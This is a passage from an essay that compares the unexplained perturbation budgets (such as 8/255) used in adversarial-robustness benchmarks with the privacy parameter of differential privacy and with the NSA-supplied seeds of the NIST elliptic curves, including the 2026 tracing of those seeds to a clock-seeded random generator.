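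Breaking seven rounds of AES does not break the full cipher, however, whereas a classifier that fails at a small, label-preserving budget also fails against an attacker with more freedom. Cryptanalysts also report how many rounds they can break, which is closer to reporting the smallest change that fools a network than to reporting a score at one fixed budget.

### The ε of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a method for publishing statistics about a group of people while limiting what anyone can learn about each person. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. It also has a parameter called ε, sometimes called a privacy budget, which is written as ε_DP in the formula below to distinguish it from the perturbation budget.

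Let M be a procedure that adds randomness to the published result, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon_{DP}} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever committed a crime. Each person privately uses a random device to decide whether to give their true answer, with probability 3/4, or the opposite answer, with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is "yes" as from someone whose true answer is "no", so ε_DP is ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who first considered both answers equally likely can become at most 75% sure of a person's true answer. The researchers can still estimate what share of people have committed a crime, because they know how often the device reverses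 an answer.

The value therefore has a clear meaning for the person in the database, and values combine by simple rules. If someone publishes two results from the same data with parameters of 0.5 and 0.6, the combined parameter is at most 1.1. Perturbation budgets have no comparable interpretation. If we know only that a network has been tested at 8/255, we can't say how likely it is to fail or how likely a person is to misread the pictures.

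Although the meaning of ε is clear, there is no agreed value for it. Introductions to the subject often recommend values around 1 or below. The US Census Bureau used a total of 19.61 for the 2020 redistricting data, under a slightly looser version of the definition. It had used 12.2 in a trial release, and increased the value after data users asked for more accurate figures. At 19.61, the factor in the formula is about 330 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak, although the actual protection may be much better. Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed organisations that used differential privacy and reported in 2019 that they had found no consensus on how to choose ε. They proposed a public register where organisations would disclose their values and explain their choices.

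Choosing the privacy parameter in differential privacy resembles choosing between 4/255 and 8/255, because more protection reduces accuracy in both cases. Mathematics alone doesn't settle either choice. It is therefore fairer to criticise papers for rarely explaining how they weighed the alternatives, which the proposed register would have required, than to criticise perturbation budgets merely because nobody can derive them.

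ε_DP and the perturbation budget also set different parts of their definitions. Differential privacy defines which databases are neighbours, then uses ε_DP to limit how much the results may differ between them. A perturbation budget defines which images are neighbours, and the label may not change at all between them. The closer counterpart to 8/255 is therefore the rule that neighbouring databases differ in one person's record. That rule has an obvious justification, because the aim is to protect individual people. The natural equivalent for images would be to treat pictures that show the same thing as neighbours, and the L∞ ball is a rough substitute.

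### Unexplained constants and the curve seeds

Many cryptographic standards contain constants that have to take some value, even though a wide range of values would work. Cryptographers ask for an explanation of such constants, because whoever chose them might have picked values with a secret weakness. The best-known case involves the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, these curves have the form

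$$y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b \pmod p$$

where p is a large prime number. As far as anyone knows, nearly every value of b is safe, but someone might know of a rare kind that makes the system easy to break. To prevent a deliberate choice of b, the standard derived it from a number called a seed by means of a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. The curves were called "verifiably at random", as Valsorda, a cryptographer who later offered a bounty for the origin of the seeds, noted in 2023. But outsiders could verify only that b came from the seed. They couldn't tell where the seed came from, and its supplier might have tried a huge number of seeds before finding one that gave a weak curve.

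The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Suspicion of the seeds was reasonable, because the NSA put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2014 Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had generated the seeds, recalled hashing a humorous English sentence. He no longer remembered the wording, and people searched for it for years.

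The recollection was wrong. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic that included Nicholas Carlini showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by reimplementing the procedure. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run started on 16 August 1997. The runs that Valsorda lists produced 21 valid seeds, but only ten appeared in the standards, and nobody has found the rule for rejecting the others.

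Valsorda then calculated how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, or roughly 2^26. If the NSA could choose any of those seconds and any of the first 16 valid seeds from each, it had about 2^30 options. Each option gives an unpredictable curve, so a search through them would probably find a curve with a secret weakness only if the weakness affected at least one curve in a billion or so. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described an attack using a hypothetical class of weak curves, which needed 2^70 options. Valsorda concluded that the seeds left too little freedom for a backdoor that only the NSA could use.

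Designers can reduce such doubts by deriving constants from familiar numbers. The Brainpool curves of 2005 used digits of π and e, which nobody could have arranged to suit a secret attack. This leaves much less room for manipulation than an unexplained seed, though designers still choose which numbers to use and how to turn them into a curve.

The values 0.3 and 8/255 are also unexplained constants, but nobody has suggested that a budget hides a backdoor. The concern is that researchers could choose a budget that favours one defence over another. Whole grey levels up to 16/255 give them only 16 values, or four bits of freedom, but even one bit, a choice between two budgets, can change the result of a comparison. Bouniot and colleagues found that the ranking of two versions of a defence reversed between 4/255 and 8/255, so a team that chose between those budgets after seeing the results could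 have decided which version ranked higher.

A fixed budget largely prevents this, because later teams can't adjust it to suit their own method. A budget with an explanation would prevent it just as well if everyone agreed on it beforehand. The benefit comes from fixing the number in advance. For the same reason, it would have helped to know in 2000 that the curve seeds came from a clock.

An innocent explanation for a choice resolves far fewer concerns about a budget than about a seed. Nearly all values of b appear to be equally good, so it was enough to learn that nobody had chosen one for its weakness. A larger budget, however, makes the test harder and changes the correct label of more images. If Mądry and colleagues now explained that they had picked 8 because it is a power of two, that would clarify the history, but some pictures of horses altered within that budget would still look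 like dogs to people.
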